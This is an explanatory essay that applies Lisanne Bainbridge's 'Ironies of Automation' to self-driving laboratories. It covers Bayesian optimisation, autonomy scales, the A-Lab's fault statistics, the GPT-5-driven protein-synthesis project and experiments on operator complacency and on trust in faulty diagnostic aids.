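# The ironies of automation in self-driving laboratories

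## Bainbridge's argument and how a self-driving laboratory works

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment from the results of earlier ones, and machines carry it out and measure the outcome. Researchers have built such laboratories to look for catalysts, battery materials, alloys, thin films and better recipes for chemical reactions. People still set the goal and load the materials, and a supervisor, who may be a scientist, a student or an engineer, watches the system and steps in when something goes wrong.

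Psychologists have studied that kind of job for decades in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits. The best-known account of its difficulties is Bainbridge (1983), *Ironies of Automation*. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a process leaves its human operators the rarest and hardest tasks while taking away the practice those tasks need. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, counted about 1,800 citations of her five-page paper by late 2016. More recently, da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, applied her argument to laboratories run by artificial intelligence.

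### What Bainbridge argued

The paper came four years after the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. Operator errors had helped to cause the accident, and as Strauch recounts, managers, designers and regulators responded with calls to take operators out of such systems altogether. Bainbridge thought this would backfire. She defined an irony as a set of conditions that produces "the direct opposite of what might be expected". She argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may become, whereas engineers who automate a plant expect people to matter less.

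Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, later defined "irony" more strongly, as a solution that worsens the problem it was meant to solve. Bainbridge was more careful. She often wrote "may", and she did not call for a return to manual plants.

Bainbridge traced part of the trouble to designers, who see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to eliminate the role. She found two ironies in this attitude. The first is that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems, though she admitted that figures were scarce because people who had collected them were reluctant to publish. The second is that designers still leave the operator every task they cannot think how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job, often with little thought about how to support the person doing them.

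The operator's first duty is to monitor the automatic system and check that it is working correctly. The second, if it is not, is to call someone more experienced or carry out a take-over, which means assuming a task that the system was doing, to diagnose, stabilise, stop or repair. Bainbridge then argues from four premises to a conclusion.

1. The leftover tasks are hard. A take-over usually comes when something is already wrong with the process, so it calls for unusual actions. At that moment the operator needs to be more skilled than average and less loaded than average.
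2. People monitor a reliable system badly. One reason is attention: experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not cure this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The other reason is competence. If engineers gave a decision to the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the human has no sound standard for judging the computer's answer. Bainbridge called this an impossible task.
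3. A take-over needs a current picture of the process. Someone controlling a plant by hand carries around predictions and half-made decisions about what it will do next, and these take time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of things. A person who is out of the loop, having not been controlling the process, must either act on minimal information or wait.
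4. Skill needs use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice sends it swinging around the target. After long enough spent only monitoring, the first may perform like the second. Knowledge of the process fades in the same way, and it forms in the first place only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
5. Therefore the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human hand, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

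The premises can fail separately. A laboratory might have attentive supervisors who have forgotten how to run the instrument, or skilled ones who never look at it. The conclusion also assumes, though the premises do not state it, that a person will sometimes have to intervene and that it matters how well they do it. If software could handle every fault, or if the laboratory could stop without losing anything, all four premises could be true and little would follow from them.

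Bainbridge's evidence is uneven. Her claims about attention and novice operators rest on other researchers' experiments. She reported the claim that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators only as "some concern". Her example of operators who would switch the process to manual at night unless managers were present comes from a single plant. The paper also covers automatic control that hides a developing fault by compensating for it, and remedies such as regular hands-on practice, but these extend the argument without changing its structure.

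Bainbridge wrote mainly about the process industries, where plants make material continuously or in batches, and took some examples from aircraft. She said the right answer in any given case would depend on the size and complexity of the process, how fast it changes, how quickly and how often it or its controls fail, how variable the product and surroundings are, how simple and cheap the process is to shut down, and what the operator is like.

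Where shutdown is easy and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. An aircraft in flight cannot do that, so a person or an automatic system must stabilise it. If a process can look after itself for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge thought engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Perhaps surprisingly, frequent alarms can help, because operators who deal with them all day get plenty of practice.

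### One turn of the loop

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses the term "self-driving laboratory" only for systems that connect the choice of experiments and the interpretation of results in a closed loop, so automatic equipment alone is not enough. In a closed loop, the cycle of choosing, running, measuring and updating repeats without a person deciding each step.

A small machine at the University of Notre Dame shows the cycle plainly. Xu, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Self-Driving Laboratory Optimizes the Lower Critical Solution Temperature of Thermoresponsive Polymers*, worked with a polymer that dissolves in cool water but turns the water cloudy above about 32 °C. Dissolved salt lowers this clouding temperature, but the effect of mixing salts is hard to predict. The task was to find a mixture of sodium chloride and sodium bromide that would bring the clouding temperature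 to 26 °C.

The first step is to choose a mixture. The researchers had measured 13 mixtures to give the software a starting point. A statistical model fitted to those results predicts the clouding temperature of any mixture, with a margin of uncertainty. The software scores a dense grid of possible mixtures and picks the highest-scoring one.

The next step is to translate the design into a protocol. In the second round, the chosen concentrations were 0.452 moles per litre of sodium chloride and 0.796 of sodium bromide. These had to be converted into volumes of particular stock solutions for a pump to deliver to a particular vial. King lists this translation as a separate step and points out that a valid design can still be turned into the wrong instructions for an instrument.

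The machine then runs the protocol. Pumps and valves fill the vial, and a small electric element heats it. As the temperature rises, a lamp shines through the vial onto a light sensor. The software records the clouding temperature as the temperature at which the light reaching the sensor falls to half its starting value. The researchers averaged three repeats for each mixture.

Last, the program adds the new result to the old ones, refits the model and chooses again. The first mixture chosen this way clouded at 24.55 °C, the second at 25.76 °C and the third at 26.08 °C, which was close enough to the target to count as a hit. The third recipe had far more chloride than the second and less than half as much bromide.

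Even here, people were more involved than the word "autonomous" suggests. Xu and colleagues describe a graphical interface where a user specifies the volume of each solution, and analysis software where a user selects the data folders. A supervisor can make or catch mistakes at either step.

### How the software chooses

The method in this example is Bayesian optimisation, the most widely used way of choosing the next experiment, according to *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025). Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026) explain its two parts for materials researchers in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*. The first is a surrogate model, which stands in for the unknown chemistry. One can picture it as a large bundle of curves, each showing a possible relation between recipe and result. Every new measurement removes the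 curves that do not fit it. The remaining curves lie close together near tested recipes, where the prediction is firm, and spread out farther away. This assumes that similar recipes give similar results, which is often reasonable for quantities such as temperature or concentration.

The second part is a scoring rule, the acquisition function, which turns prediction and uncertainty into a single number. A recipe can score well because the model predicts a good result (choosing it is "exploitation") or because the model is unsure and the result might be good ("exploration"). In the rule that Xu and colleagues used, if *d* is the predicted distance from the target and *σ* the uncertainty, the score is

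*σ* φ(*d*/*σ*) − *d* Φ(−*d*/*σ*),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. The score rises as the predicted miss shrinks, and it also rises with the uncertainty. Take two invented mixtures. The model puts one exactly on target at 26.0 °C with an uncertainty of 0.1, and the other at 25.5 °C with an uncertainty of 1.0. The first scores about 0.04 and the second about 0.20, so the machine mixes the second, the one it predicts will miss.

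This makes the readings hard for a supervisor to interpret. In a later test with three salts and a target of 25 °C, the Notre Dame machine hit the target twice, then tried a mixture about which the model was very uncertain. That mixture clouded at 24.23 °C, the next at 23.73 °C, and the final one at 25.04 °C. Somebody watching only the readings would have seen two hits followed by two misses, the second worse than the first. Deliberate exploration produces this pattern, but a pump that is starting to clog might too. Bainbridge's second premise applies even to this modest machine, because the supervisor can judge whether a choice seems acceptable but cannot redo the calculation by eye.

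In its standard form, the optimiser also relies on people to supply a fixed sequence of operations, a clear set of things to vary and a measurable goal. The simplest version, as Wakabayashi and Otsuka present it, treats measurement error as random scatter around the true value. It does not account for a sensor that always reads half a degree high, so that error would enter the model as if it were a chemical effect and influence later choices of experiment.

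### Where the scientist stands

In *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering*, Beal and Rogers (2020) adapted the car industry's standard for self-driving cars into a scale that researchers use to grade these laboratories. The scale runs from level 0, where people do essentially everything, to level 5.

At level 1 machines help with single laborious tasks such as pipetting, and the scientist sets up each one and does the rest. At level 2 software does some of the thinking, such as filling in the details of a protocol, while the scientist still runs the experiment. At level 3 the system runs several closed-loop cycles alone, and the scientist comes in for anomalies and at the end of a batch. At level 4 the system works like a laboratory assistant, handling all the protocols and routine analysis, while the scientist interprets the findings against the goals and adjusts the plan.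 At level 5 the scientist becomes a manager who sets goals and receives results. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) adds that people at level 5 would also do the maintenance and restock supplies.

Tobias and Wahab place most present laboratories at level 3, a few at level 4 and none at level 5. They make level 3 the minimum for calling a laboratory self-driving, and describe it as needing human intervention "only for anomalies". The definition of a self-driving laboratory therefore includes very nearly the job Bainbridge warned about. This job is not new in chemistry, since Tobias and Wahab date the first level 3 system for separating chemical compounds to 1982, the year Bainbridge first presented her paper at a conference.

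Authors disagree about the grades. Tobias and Wahab place the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders, at level 4, as do Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) uses it as the model case of level 5, free of human supervision. Fox and Martens (2026), in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, use level 3 for laboratories that people operate remotely and do not close the loop until level 4. A level therefore means little unless the reader knows who assigned it. All these scales also grade how much the machine does, while King insists on reporting reliability separately. Reliability matters more for Bainbridge's argument, because supervising a level 3 laboratory that jams every hour is very different from supervising one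 that jams twice a year.

Software has recently begun to take over some of the supervision too. In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) built an agent based on a large language model. The agent sets up an optimisation run, leaves the repetitive loop to an ordinary program and steps in when progress needs interpretation. During one run, which studied how liquid droplets sit on a surface, it found and corrected a measurement failure. A technician on site still has to certify the layout of the vials before the group's flow-chemistry robot can start. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a screen of oxidants. The agent ordered measurements and flagged failed sample transfers, but nothing ran until a researcher had approved the campaign and its limits. Such agents could relieve the supervisor of much of the monitoring. But Bainbridge asked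 who would notice if an automatic alarm failed, and the same question applies to them.

By Bainbridge's conditions, a laboratory is often more forgiving than a chemical plant. The polymer machine can stop, losing only a vial of salt solution. Xu and colleagues mention a far more expensive thin-film system that takes about two hours per cycle, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. But Wu and colleagues warn that a robot arm that goes wrong can spill chemicals or break equipment.

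Faults are also common. Fox and Martens call autonomous platforms brittle when faced with clogs, precipitates and contamination that experienced technicians handle routinely. By Bainbridge's logic, these faults help supervisors stay in practice, and her final irony should apply more strongly as the machines improve. That prediction is based on industrial plants and would need to be confirmed by measurements in laboratories.

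The table below compares the plant operator's job with that of a self-driving laboratory's supervisor. The jobs differ most when the human takes over from the automation. A plant operator can do by hand what the controller was doing, whereas a supervisor who takes over from Bayesian optimisation uses scientific judgement to pick the next experiment.

| Plant operator in Bainbridge's paper | Supervisor of a self-driving laboratory | Laboratory example |
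|---|---|---|
| Start the plant, where start-up is manual | Set the goal and limits, load materials, approve the run | Certifying the vial layout (Möller and colleagues) |
| Monitor whether the automatic control is working | Check that pumps, robots and sensors did what the software ordered | Failed sample transfers (*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*) |
| Judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable | Judge whether the chosen experiments and the reading of the data make sense | Two off-target rounds in a row that turn out to be exploration (Xu and colleagues) |
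| Call a more experienced operator | Call someone who knows the robot or the optimiser | Specialists who adjust a run as conditions change (Möller and colleagues) |
| Diagnose the fault | Work out whether chemistry, instrument or software produced an odd result | A correct command that the robot fails to carry out (King) |
| Stabilise the process or shut it down | Pause the run and make samples and equipment safe | Cleaning up a simulated chemical spill (Wu and colleagues) |
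| Control the process by hand | Finish or repair the step in person, or by steering the robot from a distance | A half-finished vial transfer, a missing vial holder, a dropped vial (Wu and colleagues) |

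## The work that automation leaves to scientists

The A-Lab in Berkeley runs overnight with nobody in the room. Robots weigh and mix the starting powders (precursors), bake them, grind the products and pass them to an X-ray instrument. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) reports that a run halts when a rack jams, a sample spills or a precursor runs out, and that the robots cannot always reset it themselves. A sleeping graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

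Much of this fits Bainbridge's description of the operator's job. The student has not been following the run, has to work out from a few camera views what went wrong, and gets the task only because the robots failed at it. But one of the three faults is an empty container, which the student can't refill from bed but anyone in the room could. Bainbridge's premise was that automation leaves people an arbitrary collection of hard tasks. Evidence from working laboratories supports the claim that the collection is arbitrary more strongly than the claim that the tasks are hard.

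Sometimes very few people do all the work that automation leaves. Scientific American reports that the Innovative Genomics Institute, a genome-editing institute, has a $1 million automated system that isolates microbes from the guts of cattle, as part of a project to cut methane emissions. One automation engineer and one microbiologist run it. Presumably it takes both of them to diagnose a fault that could be in either the robot or the culture.

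### What people still do

*Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* (Ochiai, Tahara-Arai et al., 2025) calls the human work around automated experiments "care". Part of this work is planning, in which people turn the aim of an experiment into instructions a machine can follow, and schedule the equipment and reagents. For example, if a device cannot handle a 200-microlitre portion, someone has to notice and split it into two of 100. The rest is operation, which includes setting up, cleaning, restocking, monitoring and dealing with errors. The comparison with Bainbridge is easier if we also include scientific decisions and sort the work into preparing and loading, maintenance, fault recovery, judging results, and setting goals.

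Preparing and loading materials takes the most people. In a project published in February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston to find cheaper recipes for making a protein without living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and machines dispensed and measured them. Smith, Wong and colleagues write in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the human work was mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials. According to their list of contributions, twenty people prepared cell extract, made stock solutions or loaded and unloaded the machines, and six others monitored the laboratory remotely.

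Most of that is routine for trained staff. Writing the machine's instructions is harder, and Ginkgo's staff wrote all of them. For *Creativity in the BioFoundry*, Tian and Sterman (2026) interviewed nine people who build, run or use biofoundries, which are highly automated biology laboratories. Biologists at the bench adjust an experiment as they go, whereas a robot needs every step in advance. One founder told them, "You have to imagine everything that could go wrong before you hit submit." Scientists in these laboratories mostly interpret the results and plan the next round themselves, so the interviews are better evidence about supervising robots than about supervising an optimiser.

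Maintenance is largely routine as well. The A-Lab's control software keeps count of the clean sample holders for the X-ray instrument and notifies people when none are left. But parts also wear out, and maintenance then becomes fault recovery.

Recovering from a fault can be trivial or very hard, depending on whether somebody foresaw it. *AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes the A-Lab's control software. When a robot arm fails to pick up a sample, the software can send the operator an instruction and a short list of options. The operator follows the instruction and picks an option, and the program continues. Fei and colleagues wanted people with little knowledge of the laboratory to be able to handle these requests, so that the laboratory's developers would not have to do all the maintenance. If nobody has written a routine for a fault, the software can only tell the operator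 that the task has failed. The operator then has to remove the affected samples, reset the equipment and restart the rest.

Scientists still have to judge the results of every batch, and the difficult cases need someone who knows both the chemistry and the machine. Early in the protein project, the spread among repeats of the same mixture on the same plate was more than 40% of the average. In its notebook entries, GPT-5 criticised the scatter. Ginkgo's staff then tested the stock solutions by hand for precipitation and for how well the dispenser handled them. They diluted some, replaced an ingredient and made one solution more alkaline to keep its contents dissolved. The typical spread fell to 17%. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) concedes that laboratory work still involves practical details that "need experienced operators".

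Setting goals is rarer. It is also hard, but there is no alarm and no need to decide within minutes. A poor choice of goal may not become apparent until much later. The protein project minimised the cost of one fluorescent protein, a standard test case. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the winning recipes on twelve other proteins, only six reached levels detectable on a standard gel.

Fault recovery is the closest of the five kinds of work to what Bainbridge described, but only when designers did not anticipate the fault. Judging results can be just as demanding, but scientists usually have more time to do it.

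### How often people step in

Few laboratories publish counts of human intervention. In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) asked researchers to report how long a system can run with and without human help, and to separate what it has done from what it could do in theory. One of their own reactors, which handles chemicals in tiny droplets, could run for a month without stopping or cleaning, but one ingredient spoiled within two days, so somebody had to make a fresh batch. Its demonstrated unassisted lifetime was therefore two days, and its assisted lifetime was up to a month, with about fifteen visits to replace the ingredient.

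Those visits were planned and involved mixing a known chemical, but a machine that breaks down every other night could have the same two-day figure. Unassisted operating time is a useful measure of how often people must visit a laboratory, but it doesn't show what they have to do there.

*A mobile robotic chemist*, by Burger, Maffettone, Gusev and colleagues, reported a well-known 2020 run in which a free-roaming robot carried out 688 experiments in eight days while searching for better catalysts. The robot worked for 172 of the 192 hours, according to LabOnline's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst*. Benjamin Burger, the student who built and programmed it, said in the same article that the biggest challenge was making the system robust, because the run took thousands of delicate manipulations.

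If a run needs 5,000 manipulations and one in every thousand fails, the supervisor can expect five failures, and the chance of having none is below 1%. For a 95% chance of an uninterrupted run, the failure rate has to drop to about one in 100,000. ChemistryViews put the setup time for the workflow at about two years, so much of the human work came before the run started.

The A-Lab has published much more detailed figures, covering roughly March 2023 to July 2024, when it processed about 3,500 samples. Fei and colleagues counted "exceptions", or errors that the control software detected. After a recoverable exception, the software tries again or asks a person to fix the problem, while an unrecoverable exception ends the task.

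| Step in the A-Lab | Tasks | With an exception | With an unrecoverable exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing and mixing powders (up to 16 samples) | 333 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Heating in a box furnace (up to 8 samples) | 403 | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Heating in a controlled gas (up to 4 samples) | 27 | 22.2% | 7.4% |
| Grinding and recovering the powder | 2,818 | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| X-ray measurement | 2,658 | 4.7% | 1.2% |
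| Handing over the finished sample | 2,574 | 0.1% | 0.04% |

These small percentages add up because each sample passes through several steps. If errors at different steps are independent, about one in seven samples that take the box-furnace route meets an exception, and about one in thirteen meets an unrecoverable one. The percentages imply about 277 exceptions in total, or one every two days, and 84 failed tasks, or roughly one a week, which is often enough to keep a supervisor in some practice.

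The figures only approximate the rate of human intervention. They include some automatic retries, which would make the true rate lower, but they omit faults the software did not detect and ordinary chores that people stepped in to do.

Exceptions were more often recoverable in steps for which Fei and colleagues had written more error-handling routines. Grinding had 15 routines, and 76% of its exceptions were recoverable. The X-ray step had 11 routines and a recovery rate of 75%, box-furnace heating had two and a rate of 15%, and weighing had one and a rate of zero. Fei and colleagues blamed worn-out hardware and communication errors that had not appeared in trial runs for the unrecoverable errors, which they expected to become less common as they added routines. If so, each new routine will spare the student a familiar fault, and a growing share of the faults that still need a person will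 be ones nobody has seen before. Bainbridge's premise that automation leaves people the hard tasks should therefore describe a mature laboratory better than a new one.

The accounts from 2026 are less exact. Scientific American reports that the A-Lab still wakes students, but not how often. Smith and colleagues found two faulty designs among the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed over six rounds. They did not count jams, stops or repairs, even though six people were monitoring the laboratory.

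### Dull work that multiplies

By the A-Lab's figures, the typical human task in the laboratory was putting a finished sample into storage. The last step, which almost never fails, is a notice asking an operator to do this. It ran 2,574 times, about nine times for every exception.

Builders of autonomous laboratories aim to hand researchers' most laborious and time-consuming tasks to robots, according to *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026). *The digitalisation paradox of everyday scientific labour* (Ribeiro, Meckin, Balmer and Shapira, 2023) studied synthetic biologists through observation, interviews and a survey. It found that automation had also created mundane work. People checked, shared and standardised data, and they prepared, repaired and supervised robots.

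*How are everyday scientific practices influenced by automation and digitalization?*, the University of Manchester's summary of the study, distinguishes "amplification" from "diversification". Amplification is an increase in the time people spend on tasks, old or new, because of automation. Diversification is a change in the kinds of task they do. A robot that runs ten times as many samples might cause both, because somebody has to check more readings and also clean the robot. Performance measures tend to miss this work because they count scientific outputs. In *When AI complicates our work instead of simplifying it*, Ribeiro adds that many workers may see the new tasks as mundane.

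The study covered synthetic biology in general and predates the current generation of laboratories run by language models. It also does not show that scientists do more drudgery per result, which would require comparing hours worked with experiments completed. Still, it is evidence against the simplest reading of Bainbridge, in which the machine takes the easy work and people keep the hard part, because the work left to people can also be dull and constant.

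The collection of tasks left to scientists does look arbitrary, though for more reasons than Bainbridge gave. Some are tasks that designers could not automate. Ochiai and colleagues argue that engineers could go on automating care piece by piece without ever finishing. A programmer can write a check for each place a tube of ethanol might stand, but would have to rewrite the checks for the next experiment. Other tasks stay with people by choice. The A-Lab's operators sometimes heat samples by hand in outside furnaces to process more of them. Ginkgo chose not to let GPT-5 write the machine's protocols, so that the model would explore chemistry instead of debugging robots.

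The work does not always fall to the scientist whose experiment it is. Tian and Sterman's interviewees described staff who "babysit" a million-dollar robot, and one founder said the machine moves responsibility for making the experiment work from the researcher to whoever manages the facility. Another, who runs a commercial biofoundry, said customers receive all the machine data they would need to trace a bad plate to a failing pipette, but complain to their account manager instead. Scientists who use such facilities get results without practising diagnosis, because the staff do it for them.

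### Three ways to get a zero

Whoever receives the results has to interpret them, and a mistake at this step can do the most damage in a closed loop. The protein in Ginkgo's experiments glows green, so brightness shows how much of it a mixture has made. If a mixture doesn't glow at all, someone has to decide what that means.

A negative result may be valid, meaning that the machine made the intended mixture and measured it correctly, but the recipe does not work. For instance, Smith and colleagues found that too much potassium phosphate cut production to almost nothing.

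A result may be an invalid measurement, in which the experiment went as planned and the sample could be excellent, but the reading is wrong. *AI for Science in Space* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) gives the example of a spectrometer that returns data from the wrong target.

Or it may be an operational failure, in which the intended experiment never took place. One of GPT-5's two faulty plates failed this way. GPT-5's code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres, so every well ended up with only glucose and ribose. The plate produced no protein, but this gave no evidence about the recipes it was meant to test. King warned about this kind of translation error.

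The optimiser should learn from a valid negative. Someone should remeasure the sample after an invalid measurement and repeat the experiment after an operational failure. A program that receives only a zero in each case will treat all three as valid negatives.

The harm spreads because Bayesian optimisation assumes that similar recipes give similar results. Take an invented case in which the model expects every recipe to yield 1.0 gram per litre, with an uncertainty *s* of 0.5 and a measurement error *n* of 0.1. A pump fails and the program records a yield of zero. For a neighbouring recipe whose yield has a correlation *ρ* of 0.8 with that of the first, the new estimate is

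1.0 + *ρ* × *s*² / (*s*² + *n*²) × (0 − 1.0) ≈ 0.23.

The uncertainty for that neighbour falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, although nobody has tested it. A distant recipe still has a prediction of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.5. The lower prediction and the lower uncertainty both steer the optimiser away from the whole neighbourhood, including any excellent recipe there.

A false zero is harder to correct than a false success. A reading that is too high leads the optimiser to run more experiments nearby, and their lower results correct the model after a few wasted runs, provided the fault does not recur. After a false zero, the optimiser may not test that region again for a long time, so the error can last until the end of the campaign.

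Discarding every suspicious zero can also mislead the model. If a supervisor deletes valid negatives, the model will keep predicting good results in a bad region and proposing experiments there. Some failures also depend on the recipe. For example, an ingredient that tends to precipitate may block or disrupt the dispenser at high concentrations. Training the optimiser on those readings will lead it to rate the chemistry as poor, but leaving them out will lead it to keep proposing mixtures the machine cannot make.

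Volk and Abolhasani simulated a milder problem, purely random error, on a mathematical test function with six variables. As they added noise, the optimiser's best results got worse and its model became less certain. They warned that running more experiments often cannot make up for imprecise ones. Their simulation did not include failures that always shift the reading in the same direction, which are harder to average out.

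Laboratories can supply some of the missing information. Ginkgo's plates included control mixtures with known outcomes, and a brightness reading before incubation confirmed that the cell extract had been added. From the fourth round, Smith and colleagues also gave GPT-5 records of liquid-handling errors and the true incubation times, which could increase from 20 hours to 30 when the laboratory was busy. Results improved sharply in that round. But GPT-5 also gained internet access and a key paper on the subject, and the staff had improved the DNA and the cell extract, so nobody can tell how much the error records helped.

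Records like these cover only what the machine can sense. One of Tian and Sterman's interviewees described heating bacteria to 42 °C. At the bench, he put the plate in a water bath. The robot sets it on a metal heater, and because the plate comes from a different manufacturer, it may not sit flush, leaving a gap. The log would record the correct heater setting even if the bacteria never reached 42 °C. He said he would suspect the gap if the experiment failed on the robot, because he had done the heating by hand.

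## Noticing that an automated experiment has gone wrong

The biologist with the ill-fitting plate would think of the gap only after an experiment had failed. Often there is no obvious failure. The run continues, the log looks ordinary and the yields are believable, so a supervisor has to become suspicious without any prompting. Bainbridge gave several reasons why people are bad at this, and some apply to laboratories more than others do.

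### Watching and checking

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on attention from vigilance studies that Mackworth published in 1950. She concluded that an automatic alarm with a sound signal has to monitor for rare abnormalities. In the A-Lab, the messages to students serve as this alarm for exceptions that the software detects.

Limited human attention matters mainly for faults the software does not recognise, because nobody gets a message about those. Going back to manual work would only partly help. Bainbridge noted that people who control a plant by hand notice odd behaviour in the readings they use for control, but may be just as poor at noticing changes in the others.

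Supervisors can still check an automated experiment from time to time, but they may become complacent, which means checking the system less than its actual reliability warrants. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale for measuring people's tendency towards complacency, adds the condition that the poor monitoring must lead to a failure in performance. It cites several studies in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

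Checking a good machine less often is sensible up to a point. Suppose a check costs *c* hours of work, faults that raise no alarm arrive at a rate of *λ* per day, and each wastes *h* hours of work for every day it lasts. With a check every *T* days, a fault lasts about *T*/2 days before someone finds it, so the daily cost is

*c*/*T* + *λhT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*λh*). To put invented numbers in, let a check take half an hour and let a silent fault turn up every 100 days and waste four hours a day. The supervisor should then check every five days. If the machine improves until such faults come only every 400 days, the best interval merely doubles, to ten days. A supervisor who responded to the fourfold improvement by checking a quarter as often would be complacent.

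Real supervisors can't do this sum, because they don't know how often silent faults occur.

People supervising an automated experiment also have other work to do. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experiments, complacency sets in when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. A graduate student who is supposed to monitor a robot while writing a paper faces much the same competing demands.

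### An alarm that stayed silent

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) measured what people do when an alarm system misses a fault. They had 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded, supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system automatically kept the cabin's gases, temperature and pressure within limits, but occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor malfunctioned. A computer aid then raised an alarm, named the cause and listed the steps the student had to take to deal with it.

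The students could check the aid at any time by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the past four minutes. Each display disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers could count every check. The students also had to record one reading every minute and click on a symbol that appeared at unpredictable moments.

All the students first practised finding and managing faults by hand, and were warned that the aid could fail. During training with the aid, half of them saw it catch all ten faults. For the other half, it missed two of the ten, and the experimenter's feedback made them aware of the misses. The students then took a 100-minute test with 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

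Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked the tenth fault until the system was in an extremely critical state, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced misses in training. The groups were small, so these percentages probably represent eight of ten students and two of eleven. By the 13th fault the gap had nearly closed, at 22.2% against 18.2%, presumably because the first group had learned more from one real miss than from the warning.

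Students who had experienced the aid missing faults also checked the readings more often while it was silent, about 19 times a minute compared with 14 for those who had not. But students who caught the tenth fault had not checked detectably more often than those who overlooked it. With 23 people, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from extra checking.

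Experiencing misses did not protect students against the wrong diagnosis. About 74% followed it, with almost equal numbers from each group. Over the first nine faults, the students who later rejected it had checked 89% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, while those who accepted it had checked 49%. An earlier experiment by Bahner and colleagues found the reverse pattern: students who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more when there was no alarm. People apparently become wary of the particular function that failed. A supervisor whose robot arm has dropped vials may watch the arm closely but still trust the dispenser.

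Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, studied wrong diagnoses more closely, using a newer version of the simulation and 88 students. The aid gave five or twenty correct diagnoses in a row, then a wrong one. Half the students had also been given a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Of these students, 4.5% accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 20.4% of the others.

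The students were not more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones. Among those with no earlier failure, six out of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three out of 22 did so after twenty. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if carelessness simply built up with every success. Two hours may be too short for the effect to appear.

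Even students who checked the readings could miss that the diagnosis was wrong. Eleven students in all accepted it, and five of them had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in, much like Bainbridge's operators who copied numbers into a log.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from following a faulty aid. The experiments support this conclusion for instructions, since students made errors even though all of them had heard the warning. Training looks more promising, because a single wrong diagnosis cut later errors by more than three quarters. Staged faults are therefore an obvious candidate for training laboratory staff.

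There seems to be no comparable experiment with people who supervise self-driving laboratories. The students worked for a few hours and encountered a fault about every seven minutes. Failures are much rarer in a laboratory, which should make supervisors check less. But many supervisors built or debugged the machine themselves and have experienced its failures firsthand, as the more careful students had. A scientist who joins once everything runs smoothly is more like the students who had only heard a warning.

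### Choices that a supervisor cannot retrace

Even a conscientious supervisor cannot redo the optimiser's calculation. Bainbridge attributed this to the computer's speed, the number of variables it handles and the exactness of its criteria. When a cycle takes two hours, as in the thin-film system, speed is a smaller problem than the number of variables. A supervisor can plot two salts against a clouding temperature and see roughly where the optimiser is heading, but nobody can picture a recipe with a dozen ingredients that way.

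Bainbridge thought that if people had to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a pace that people could follow, even if this was somewhat less efficient. In a laboratory this might mean changing one ingredient at a time, which would remove much of the reason for using Bayesian optimisation.

Endsley (2023) extended the argument to machine learning in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*. Older automation could be hard to understand, but it followed rules that people had written. A system that has learned from data contains no distinct rules to read, and even its developers may not know which features of a situation it responds to. Users have to work out from experience what it will do. If it keeps learning, their understanding can become outdated without their noticing.

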